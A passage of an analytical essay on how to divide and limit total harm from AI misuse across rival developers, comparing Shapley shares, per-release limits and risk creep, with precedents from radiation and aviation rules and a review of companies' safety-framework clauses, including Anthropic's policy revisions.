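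usage share of model i = total × (observed misuse of i) / (observed misuse of all models)

Dividing the total in proportion to incidents requires an estimate of the total and a count of incidents, but not estimates for sets of models that never existed. It also reflects what attackers did. If they all use C, C gets 100 units and the others get none, which most people would find easier to understand than giving 20 to a model that nobody misused.

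The usage share has the opposite weakness to the Shapley value, because it ignores what attackers could easily have used instead. It assigns all 100 units to C's developer, although withdrawing C would prevent only 10. It assigns nothing to the developers of A and B, so they would have no reason to improve their safeguards before attackers moved to their models.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count attackers or harm. If 40% of attackers use only A and the rest use C, A accounts for 40% of the attackers but only 24 of the 84 units of harm, or 29%. When one attacker uses several models, the analyst has to divide that attack among them, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

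The most serious problem is that companies find misuse only if they look for it. Suppose attackers use any model good enough for their purpose, and carry out 20 attacks with A, 30 with B and 50 with C, each doing one unit of harm. A's developer detects 80% of the attacks that use its model, B's 50% and C's 20%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Detected attacks | 16 | 15 | 10 |
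| Usage share of the 100 units | 39 | 37 | 24 |
| Usage share if C's developer doubles its detection rate | 31 | 29 | 39 |

A has the fewest attacks but the largest share because its developer investigates the most. If C's developer doubled its detection rate, C's share would rise from 24 to 39 and its competitors' shares would fall. A company that wanted a smaller share would therefore do better to investigate less and publish nothing. Developers of open-weight models see very little of the misuse, so their usage shares could be close to zero even if people do a lot of harm with the models.

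An analyst could correct for this by dividing each count by the developer's detection rate, but nobody knows how many attacks a company missed.

The two methods can be combined. Thomson describes a version of the runway rule that divides each stretch according to weights instead of equally, which could suit ranchers who share an irrigation ditch but water different areas of land. With actual attacks as the weights, A would carry 12 units, B 29 and C 59, which takes account of both what the models make possible and what attackers chose. But with detected attacks as the weights, C's share would drop to 37, so the combined rule would still reward its developer for not looking for attacks.

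## Turning a limit on total harm into limits on single models

No developer controls total harm, so a regulator who wants to limit it has to give each developer a test for its own model. Suppose the limit is 50 units a year, half of what A, B and C together add. A rule for single models works if the total stays at or below 50 whenever every model passes. Ideally, every model would also pass whenever the total is within the limit.

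Choosing the 50 is a political decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to make it. They would have to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and allow for uncertainty about all of these.

### A limit on each model alone

The simplest rule caps every model's stand-alone contribution at 50. A, B and C contribute 60, 90 and 100, so all three fail, and each developer has to strengthen its safeguards until attackers can get no more than 50 units of uplift from its model. If the models are substitutes, the total is then 50 and stays there however many similar models other companies release. Developers can apply the rule without knowing anything about their rivals.

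The rule fails if the models' harms add up, which would happen if each model helped different attackers. One might be best at writing scam messages, another at breaking into networks and a third at sabotaging power companies. Each could add 50 units and pass, for a total of 150. Three models that each created an independent 5% chance of the same 1,000-unit disaster would also pass, with an expected total of about 143.

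The rule doesn't limit total harm when models are complements. Suppose models X and Y each add 10 units of harm on their own, so both pass easily, but together they add 100. A stricter stand-alone limit wouldn't solve this, because two models that are harmless alone could still add any amount of harm in combination.

### A limit on what each release adds

A regulator could instead limit how much each new model adds to what existing models already make possible. A limit of 10 units per release would catch complements, because Y would add 90 units once X was available. It would also have stopped A, B or C from being released first.

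But the same 100 units could arrive in smaller steps. Suppose ten companies release substitutes one after another, the first adding 10 units on its own, the second 20, and so on up to 100. Each release adds 10 units to the total, so each passes. The total reaches 50 with the fifth release and 100 with the tenth. In general, after n releases:

total added harm = sum of what each release added ≤ 10 × n

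The rule therefore keeps the total within 50 for only five releases. A single company could also exploit the rule by releasing several weaker versions before its strongest model.

The Frontier Model Forum warns about this risk creep, as do Chen and Alaga in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Williams and colleagues, who compare it to a frog not noticing that its water is slowly heating up, think it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. All these warnings are based on reasoning, since nobody has measured the total well enough to show that it has crept up.

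*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. If each release can add at most 10 units of risk, growth is exponential only if the number of releases also grows exponentially. For example, five releases in one year, ten in the next and twenty in the year after could add 50, 100 and 200 units. If each release can instead raise the total by up to 10% of its current level, the total could double about every seven releases, so growth could be exponential even with a steady number of releases per year. A limit in absolute units is therefore safer than a percentage, though it still doesn't cap the total.

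Under the same recommendations, developers of open-weight models in particular shouldn't justify each open release by comparing it with their previous one. The example shows why. If the ten models were closed, a regulator who noticed the problem after the eighth release could shut down the last three and return the total to 50. If they were open, the total could not fall below 80.

Measuring every model against the same fixed baseline would catch this sequence. The sixth model adds 60 units compared with a world without AI, so it fails a stand-alone limit of 50. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives a similar reason for comparing models with the resources of a fixed year, such as 2023. If the baseline moves as general resources improve, each new model may seem to add little even as models' abilities become dangerous.

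However, a fixed baseline doesn't prevent risk creep when harms add up. Ten models that each add 10 units by helping different attackers would all pass a stand-alone limit of 50, but the total would again be 100.

Another option is to estimate the total before each release and refuse any model that would push it above 50. This works for substitutes, complements and everything in between, and it takes one estimate of the total per release. But it favours developers who release first. Once five models have used up the 50 units, a sixth developer may release only a model that adds nothing to the total, however useful it would be to ordinary people. The rule also doesn't determine who has to cut back if the total turns out to be higher than the regulator thought, as with A, B and C.

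### A limit on Shapley shares

Shapley shares look like a fairer basis for limits, because they divide the whole total and don't depend on the order of release. If the regulator limits each model's share to 40 units, A passes with 20 and B with 35, but C fails with 45.

C's developer could pass by improving its safeguards just enough to cut C's uplift from 100 to 95. C's share would fall to 40, but the total would still be 95.

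It could also pass by doing nothing, if a rival released an equally strong model, D. The shares of A, B, C and D would then be 15, 25, 30 and 30, as with a copy of C. All four models would pass, although attackers could do as much harm as before, so a company that failed the test would have a reason to want a competitor to release a dangerous model.

A fixed limit on each model's share allows more total harm as the number of models grows. Because the shares add up to the total, a limit of 40 per share guarantees only that the total is at most 120 for three models and 160 for four.

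### Dividing the limit by the number of models

The regulator could fix this by dividing the total limit by the number of models. With three models, each Shapley share could be at most 50/3, or about 16.7 units. The shares add up to the total harm, so if every model passes, the total can't exceed 50. This also works for complements. X and Y each have a share of 50, so both would fail a limit of 25.

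Dividing a limit on stand-alone contributions in the same way would work less well. It would be too strict for substitutes, because three models that each add 16.7 units on their own add only 16.7 together, and too lax for complements, because X and Y would both pass at 10 units each.

The table shows the highest total that ten models could reach under each rule while every one of them passed.

| Rule for each model | Substitutes | Harms add up | Complements |
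|---|---|---|---|
| Adds at most 50 alone | 50 | 500 | No ceiling |
| Adds at most 10 when released | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley share of at most 40 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Adds at most 5 alone (50 ÷ 10) | 5 | 50 | No ceiling |
| Shapley share of at most 5 (50 ÷ 10) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the last rule keeps the total within 50 in every column without being needlessly strict in any of them. It is also the hardest to apply, because Shapley shares generally require an estimate for every set of models.

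A limit on each model's share can also force some companies to make further cuts because another has made its model safer. Suppose A, B and C have all improved their safeguards until each would add 50 units alone. They are substitutes, so the total is 50 and each has a share of 16.7, which just passes. If A's developer then reduces A's uplift to 20, the total is still 50, but the shares of B and C rise to 21.7 and both fail.

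A new entrant can have the same effect. If a weak model that adds only 10 units joins three models that add 50 each, the limit drops from 16.7 to 12.5. The three older models now have shares of 15.8, so they exceed the limit even though the total is unchanged. But when harms add up, the limit has to tighten. Three models at 16.7 units each use up the whole 50, so a fourth can enter only if the others cause less harm.

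Either way, each new model tightens the limit for everyone. With twenty models, each gets 2.5 units. A developer planning a year ahead would have to guess how many competitors it will have. Someone also has to count the models and decide whether a slightly modified copy of an open-weight model counts as new. If it does, anyone could tighten the limit on every company by publishing copies. Counting developers instead of models would reduce that problem, as it does for the shares.

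The idea that one company accounts for its fraction of the total risk is open to dispute. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that marginal risk has become an accepted standard that justifies taking unacceptable risks. In the discussion, its author reasons that because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the counterexample of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The combined chance is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it to 96%, a drop of 3.2 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the total. The author's figure is right for the average Shapley share, which is always the total divided by the number of developers, but it can be far off as an estimate of how much removing one developer would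 reduce the risk.

### How radiation and aviation rules split a total

Regulators in other fields have been turning total limits into limits on single sources for decades. For radiation, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources together, excluding natural background radiation and medical treatment. It also recommends a lower limit, called a dose constraint, for any single source. For radioactive waste disposal, the constraint is about 0.3 millisieverts a year. The UK uses 0.3 millisieverts a year for a new source and 0.5 for all discharges from one site.

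Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts each would give someone 0.9, which is within the limit of 1, but four would give 1.2. The constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the limit. It works because few people live close enough to several sources to get the full dose from each, and because the limit still applies to the total. The AI equivalent would be a limit on each model and a regular check on the total. The equivalent of the British site constraint would be a limit on all of one developer's models together.

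In aviation, the International Federation of Airworthiness explains how engineers arrived at the target for a single kind of failure. They started from accident statistics and accepted that about 10% of accidents involved aircraft systems, which came to four accidents per 10 million flight-hours. To improve on that, they set an objective of less than one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided by 100:

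(1 per 10 million hours) ÷ 100 = 1 per billion hours

This matches the figure that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes from a 1988 document by the US aviation regulator. The starting figures imply about four accidents per million flight-hours from all causes, so the one-in-a-billion target covers only a small part of the total risk of flying. The target also depends on the assumed number of failure conditions. If an aircraft had 200 such conditions and each just met the target, the combined rate for all systems would be twice the objective.

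Both precedents depend on harms adding up, as radiation doses do and the small chances of separate failures nearly do. When harms add up, a source's stand-alone contribution, leave-one-out contribution and Shapley share are equal, so radiation regulators have never had to choose between them. The three measures differ if models are substitutes for one another. Dividing a stand-alone limit the way aviation does would then hold ten models to a total of 5 units when society was willing to accept 50.

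A rule in European transport looks closer to the situation in AI. According to Williams and colleagues, it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If AI models are substitutes, this rule would stop total harm from rising above 100 but would never bring it down to 50. If their harms add up, every new model could add another 100. The rule makes more sense for trains, because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas old AI models often stay available.

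Aviation does offer a useful idea, which is to divide the limit among the ways things can go wrong. Engineers define a failure condition by its effect on the plane, so the loss of a system together with its backup counts as one condition. An AI regulator could similarly split the 50 units among kinds of attack, for example 30 for fraud and 20 for ransomware. Every model would then have to add no more than 30 units through fraud and no more than 20 through ransomware. If models are substitutes within each kind of attack, the total is at most 50 however many models there are:

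total = (largest uplift for fraud) + (largest uplift for ransomware) ≤ 30 + 20

This also handles models that help different attackers, which the plain stand-alone limit did not. It would still fail for models that complement each other within one kind of attack, so the regulator would need to test likely combinations too. And the kinds of attack aren't fully separate, because passwords stolen in one attack can be used to gain access in another.

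A single cut-off at 50 may also suggest that the estimates are more precise than they are. UK nuclear regulators instead use two figures for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The hundredfold gap leaves room for judgement, and AI regulators would need at least as much room.

### Proposals for the whole AI sector

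Several researchers have proposed measures that apply to all AI developers at once, but most are common standards or adjustable safeguards rather than limits on total harm.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want every leading company to use the same minimum thresholds and the same way of measuring them, so that outsiders can compare and audit the results. They illustrate the need with two models from April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as reaching a formal threshold, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger model triggered nothing under it. (Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.)

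For cyberattacks, they estimate the extra yearly damage with a formula much like SaferAI's, then scale it by how people can access the model. A public API counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights can count as more. A model as capable as Mythos Preview on a public API would add about $68 billion in damage a year.

They compare this with $1 billion, the figure in the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Getting below that figure would require restrictions that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. SB 53 applies the figure to a single incident, so Anterola and colleagues treat $1 billion a year only as a rough reference.

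The $68 billion is very uncertain, because they chose most of the inputs themselves. It is also an estimate of gross harm, because it leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. About 73% of it comes from simple, common attacks such as phishing, where they think AI defences are most mature. Even if defenders stopped all the extra harm from those attacks, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that public access exceeds the reference looks much more reliable than the exact figure. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

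A common limit of $1 billion would still apply to each model separately. If ten companies' models each just met it, total harm could range from $1 billion if the models were perfect substitutes to $10 billion if the harms added up, and could be higher if the models were complements. Dividing the limit by ten would give each company $100 million, which under the same assumptions would mean limiting attackers to about 0.15% of public API access.

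*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with tolerance levels that society has set in advance. The same issue arises if the regulator compares each developer's estimate separately with the same tolerance, because the total can exceed it even when no single estimate does. The regulator therefore needs one estimate for all the models together.

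Some proposals treat risk as a budget. *CENTRY* adds up separate allowances for a system's data, hardware and models, and monitors how much of each allowance the system uses. This approach is meant for the parts of one AI system, and extending it to rival models would mean assuming that their harms add up.

A budget could also be tradable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes annual allowances for the computing power that companies use to run AI models for consumers. Companies could save unused allowances or sell them. The proposal aims to improve efficiency, not prevent misuse, but its distinction between cap-and-trade and credit programmes applies to both goals. In cap-and-trade, the government fixes the total, whereas in a credit programme each company earns credits for staying below a baseline, so total emissions can keep rising as the economy grows. A limit on what each AI release adds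 to total harm is like a credit programme in that it restrains each company without capping the total.

Trading misuse allowances would be much harder than trading allowances for computing power or carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so one company's cut makes up for another's increase. But suppose models A, B and C are substitutes that would each add 50 units of harm alone. If A's developer cut A's uplift to 40 and sold the 10 units to B's developer, B's uplift could rise to 60. Total harm would then rise from 50 to 60, because A's cut prevented no harm while B and C were available.

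The most elaborate proposal borrows from banking. After the crisis of 2007–08, regulators, who already had rules to protect individual banks, added "macro-prudential" rules to protect the financial system as a whole. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI policy has developed only the equivalent of the rules for individual banks. Safety frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities deal with one model or one release at a time, and few tools exist for risk that builds up across companies.

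Mehta proposes that a government body collect reports from AI developers and score each model by how far the damage could spread if it stopped doing what its developer intended:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

A higher score would require larger safety buffers, such as more testing, independent audits and slower deployment. Buffers would also have to be larger for models that had less outside testing or behaved less consistently under attack. The largest developers would face stricter rules, as the largest banks do. The government body would also monitor the sector as a whole by tracking how fast the leading developers' combined score was rising, along with other signs of rapid progress. If the score rose quickly, the body would have to decide publicly, with reasons, whether to increase the buffers for everyone.

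This plan has several gaps as a way of enforcing a total limit. The index measures how fast risk is growing, not how high it is. If the total rose to 100 and stayed there, the index would stop showing a surge, and buffers could relax because Mehta wants them to loosen in calmer periods. Autonomy and reach are measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the sector, so if every system became more autonomous at the same rate, the autonomy part of the score wouldn't change. Mehta considers this useful, but this kind of moving baseline also allows risk creep. The plan also covers only models that companies use internally, and leaves public releases, which matter most for misuse by outsiders, to a later phase.

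Mehta acknowledges three limits to the comparison with banking. Nobody can check an AI model's abilities the way auditors check a bank's capital against its accounts. AI progresses over weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. Central banks can lend to banks in a crisis, but there is no equivalent rescue if a dangerous AI system spreads. The proposal would start as a voluntary pilot, because the US agencies it names have no authority to require such reports.

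Banks that calculate their own risk have tended to choose assumptions that make it look small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the same concern about AI companies, since a numerical limit gives them a reason to produce low estimates. Under the latest international banking rules, a bank's own estimate can't reduce its risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Any of the limits in this section could use a similar floor. With the same percentage, if a standard method put C's contribution at 100 units, C's developer couldn't report less than 72.5.

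### No framework with a total limit

None of the reviews described here reports a company safety framework that sets a numerical limit on the total harm from all developers' models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* noted in early 2025 that no developer had explicitly set even its own risk tolerance. By the end of that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies still typically described their tolerances with words like "severe" or "acceptable".

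Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks may come closest to turning a limit on total harm into a limit on single models. According to Anterola and colleagues, it applies when a model gives enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold uses the right quantity and has a baseline, but it has no number and covers only Google's own models.

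The companies recognise that total harm depends on all of them. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. But even the scale of harm a shared limit should refer to is unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum describes catastrophic economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, at least ten times the $1 billion figure in SB 53.

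No regulator has the power to enforce such a limit either. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so ten companies could each comply with the law while total harm exceeded any level the public would accept. Anterola and colleagues think enforcement might eventually come through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a successor to the California law.

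## Checking a developer's claim that its model adds little risk

No regulator limits total harm, so the decision to release a model usually rests with its developer. The developer may argue that attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model. This is sometimes true, as when B and C are available and A adds nothing to the 100 units. But a developer whose model would add 30 units has a strong reason to make the same argument, so someone else, such as an auditor, a regulator or the company's own board, needs a way to check it.

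The claim concerns the model's leave-one-out contribution, which depends on other companies' models as much as on the developer's own. A reviewer can test it by asking:

1. What is the baseline?
2. Which rival model is the developer relying on?
3. Is that rival at least as useful to attackers for the same threat, after counting both models' safeguards?
4. Would attackers know about the rival and switch to it?
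5. How much harm do all the models make possible together?
6. What would that total be if every developer made the same claim?

Asking which baseline the developer used and which rival model it has in mind takes a few minutes and is sometimes enough to judge the claim. The harm that C adds, for example, ranges from 100 units to none depending on the baseline. Nobody can check a claim that similar models are available until the developer names one, gives its version, and states whether people can download its weights or only use it through a company's service.

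### Comparing the two models

According to Williams and colleagues, the developer has to establish that a rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. They found that companies' policies don't explain how to establish any of these.

Measuring capability is hard even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, while still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A developer may have to judge a rival's model from published test scores alone, and these can be incomplete, come from different methods or exaggerate what the model can do. If the developer overestimates the rival's model, it will relax safeguards that were still preventing harm.

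The comparison must also be about the same threat. Epoch AI's measurements showed that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, so a rival that matches a new model on general tests may still be much less useful to a hacker.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge. Companies keep some of them confidential, and a model's answers don't reveal all of them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack a rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work.

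Anthropic, for example, ran its contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, puts the number of people involved at about 50,000 and explains that the traffic was labeled for internal use. If a company can overlook a gap in its own safeguards for most of a year, its competitors are unlikely to assess them accurately from outside.

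Direct tests, such as those Anthropic's researchers ran on GLM-5.3 and Claude models, are better evidence than published descriptions. Ideally, the testers would not work for any company whose models they test. Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards can wrongly conclude that dropping its own would add no risk. Suppose A is as capable as C but adds only 60 units because its safeguards are better. A's developer believes that C's safeguards never work, so that C adds 100 units, and it plans to drop its own safeguards because it thinks this would change nothing. If C's safeguards actually limit C to 70 units, dropping A's safeguards raises the total from 90, the level due to B, to 100. Without B, the total would rise from 70 to 100.

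### Whether attackers would switch

Even if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the claim holds only if attackers know about that model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The developer should have to provide evidence for each of these conditions. It could check its records for signs that people it refused or banned went elsewhere, and test its model in combination with the rival's on the tasks it is worried about.

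Without such evidence, a reviewer can calculate the added harm under different assumptions. If the share of attackers who use only A could be anywhere from zero to 40%, an honest claim would be that dropping A's safeguards adds between 0 and 16 units of harm, not that it adds none.

The whole argument also fails if any part of it does, so the doubts about each part add up. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure of each of three judgements, about the rival's capability, whether its safeguards are weaker and whether attackers would switch. If the judgements are independent, the reviewer should be only about 51% sure that the claim is true. Williams and colleagues also warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could make this worse.

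### If every developer made the same claim

A reviewer who has confirmed that a model adds only 10 units of risk still needs to know the total, because adding 10 units may be acceptable when the existing risk is 10 units but not when it is 90.

The reviewer should also check what happens when several companies use the argument at once. Suppose models A, B and C are equally capable substitutes, and good safeguards hold each of them to 60 units of uplift, so the total is 60. C's developer then neglects its safeguards, and C's uplift rises to 100. The developers of A and B each correctly conclude that relaxing their own safeguards would add nothing to the total, and they let their models' uplift rise to 95. The total stays at 100. But if C's developer later repairs its safeguards, the total falls only to 95. It would have fallen to 60 if the other two developers had kept their safeguards in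 place.

The slower version of this is risk creep. Williams and colleagues describe a faster version as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a fairly good comparison before it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so testing only the version that OpenAI planned to publish would have understated the risk. OpenAI's researchers therefore also tested versions that they had made as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

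Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even the altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk. They also reported that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

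This comparison avoids several of the usual difficulties. OpenAI could download its rivals' models and run the same tests on them, so it didn't have to rely on their published scores. Safeguards mattered less, because attackers can remove them from any open-weight model. Someone who already has the hardware to run one of these models can also switch to another fairly easily. OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against a threshold that doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model.

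A reviewer would still object that test scores measure only what a model can do, and that turning them into expected harm takes further assumptions about attackers. OpenAI also set the threshold itself. If its researchers worked harder to draw out the abilities of gpt-oss than those of rival models, the comparison would overstate what gpt-oss added, though this would at least err on the side of caution.

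The more serious objection is that nobody can recall published weights. Suppose the best earlier open-weight model would add 90 units of harm on its own and gpt-oss would add 92. Publishing gpt-oss then permanently raises the minimum total harm by 2 units, and the next open-weight developer can compare its model with 92 instead of 90. After five releases that each add 2 units, counting gpt-oss, the minimum is 100. OpenAI's threshold for high capability is the only part of the comparison that would stop this, so it matters a great deal whether the company set it at the right level.

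### What other companies' policies allow

Williams and colleagues collected the wording of companies' safety frameworks as of October 2025. The frameworks differ in what they compare a model with and in what a company must show.

| Company and version | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model with comparable dangers and weaker safeguards | Relaxing safeguards must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and several other conditions apply |
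| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | The new model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whatever else could bring about the same threat | The model counts as critical only if the threat wouldn't occur without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | The company considers the extra capability as part of a wider assessment |
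| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The model passes the threshold if it gives "material" extra help |

OpenAI's conditions come closest to the questions a reviewer would ask. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer's model exists and lacks comparable protection. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information supporting this claim.

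Two of these conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase, so an increase of 2 units might qualify, or one of 20 might not. Staying more protective than a competitor is easy if the competitor has almost no safeguards. In the example with equally capable models, A and B met this condition when they rose to 95. The clause also doesn't require a developer to restore its old safeguards if the other developer improves, so the total could stay at 95.

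Meta uses a version of the but-for test, asking whether a model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe that wouldn't happen without it. Among A, B and C, only C meets this test, for the 10 units that need it. If a rival releases an equally strong D, none of the four does. The test works better for complements such as X and Y, which would both meet it because each is essential to the 80 units that need both. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. They also point out that Meta weighs benefits when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, which makes a lenient release more likely. Other companies could then cite that release as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

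Google DeepMind's clause is about security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. Google can still lower a model's security if publicly available models are about as capable and less secure. A reviewer should ask whether those models are open-weight. If they are closed, the public can use them only with their developers' safeguards in place, whereas someone who stole Google's weights could remove the safeguards.

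Microsoft, Amazon and Meta make the comparison earlier, to help determine whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, but a company whose model never crosses the threshold has no such change to announce. This makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a competitor's release has changed the outcome.

Regulation doesn't settle the matter either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open-weight ones when deciding how well to protect their weights. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

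### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic has rewritten its clause more than any other company. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and only after consulting governments. The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence.

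Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the clause to ordinary competition with developers that had weaker safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would be small in that case. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and to press the US government to act. The clause remained through version 2.2, from May 2025.

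That clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought Anthropic had firmly promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point out that the footnote made all of the commitments conditional in principle. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the next version, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them, but he concedes that it was easy to get a different impression.

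Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. It separated the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But strong security against theft by governments, which used to be required for more capable models, became a recommendation. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

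Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two weapons thresholds, only one of which has a dated baseline. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons applies when a model can replace experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". The threshold for known weapons applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training. It has no dated baseline, so a reviewer would have to ask what to compare that help with.

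The new policy is clearer about absolute risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the models add little to what other companies' models already make possible. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards.

If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to justify going ahead, it must also discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, its models' benefits, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the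 officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

These rules are stricter than any of the other companies' clauses, but Anthropic decides when they apply. If it rates the risk from the whole industry as low, it doesn't have to analyse its competitors. It also decides whether a marginal argument played a "major" role or a supporting one. Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each of three developers could call the risks from the other two unavoidable, although the three together could avoid them all.

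Comparisons with competitors can also add to Anthropic's obligations under the policy. If another company finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. For models that can automate most AI research, it promises to delay where necessary if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

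### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies these changes by arguing that the danger depends on every developer, so one company can't make the world safe alone. The example with A, B and C shows the problem. Suppose each developer would lose 30 units a year by adopting perfect safeguards, counting delays and lost benefits in the same units as harm. If only C's developer adopts them, it loses 30 units to reduce harm by 10, from 100 to 90. If all three adopt them, they lose 90 units and prevent 100, so the safeguards are worthwhile for the group but not for any developer acting alone.

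But the argument depends on the models being substitutes. If each model helped different attackers, C's developer would prevent all 100 of C's units at a cost of 30, whatever its competitors did. So a company that appeals to collective action should have to show that attackers would switch to another model, as it would for any other claim about marginal risk.

Anthropic also makes a stronger argument, that acting alone could make things worse. If a careful company paused while others continued, it writes in its policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. This argument is much harder to check, since it depends on guesses about how much the company's research matters and how its rivals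 would react.

Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's collective-action argument, but they think that if only joint action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. Karnofsky thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. Williams and Freund recognise that the politics are difficult, but they still find that Anthropic is doing less than its own argument calls for.

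They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have prompted others to act. A report describing the risk as unacceptably high would probably not have the same effect if the company carried on anyway. Other companies may also cite the change to justify weakening their own promises without adopting the new reports.

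Even so, their view was negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. If it had left both its promise and its footnote in place, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that is open about its limits to one that holds on to promises it won't keep. They also like the Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they note that the company hasn't lowered any existing safeguards.

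The argument is a reasonable defence for a company that won't bear a very large cost alone, but a weak one for removing safeguards the company has already built, because it has already paid much of their cost and some attackers may not switch to another model.

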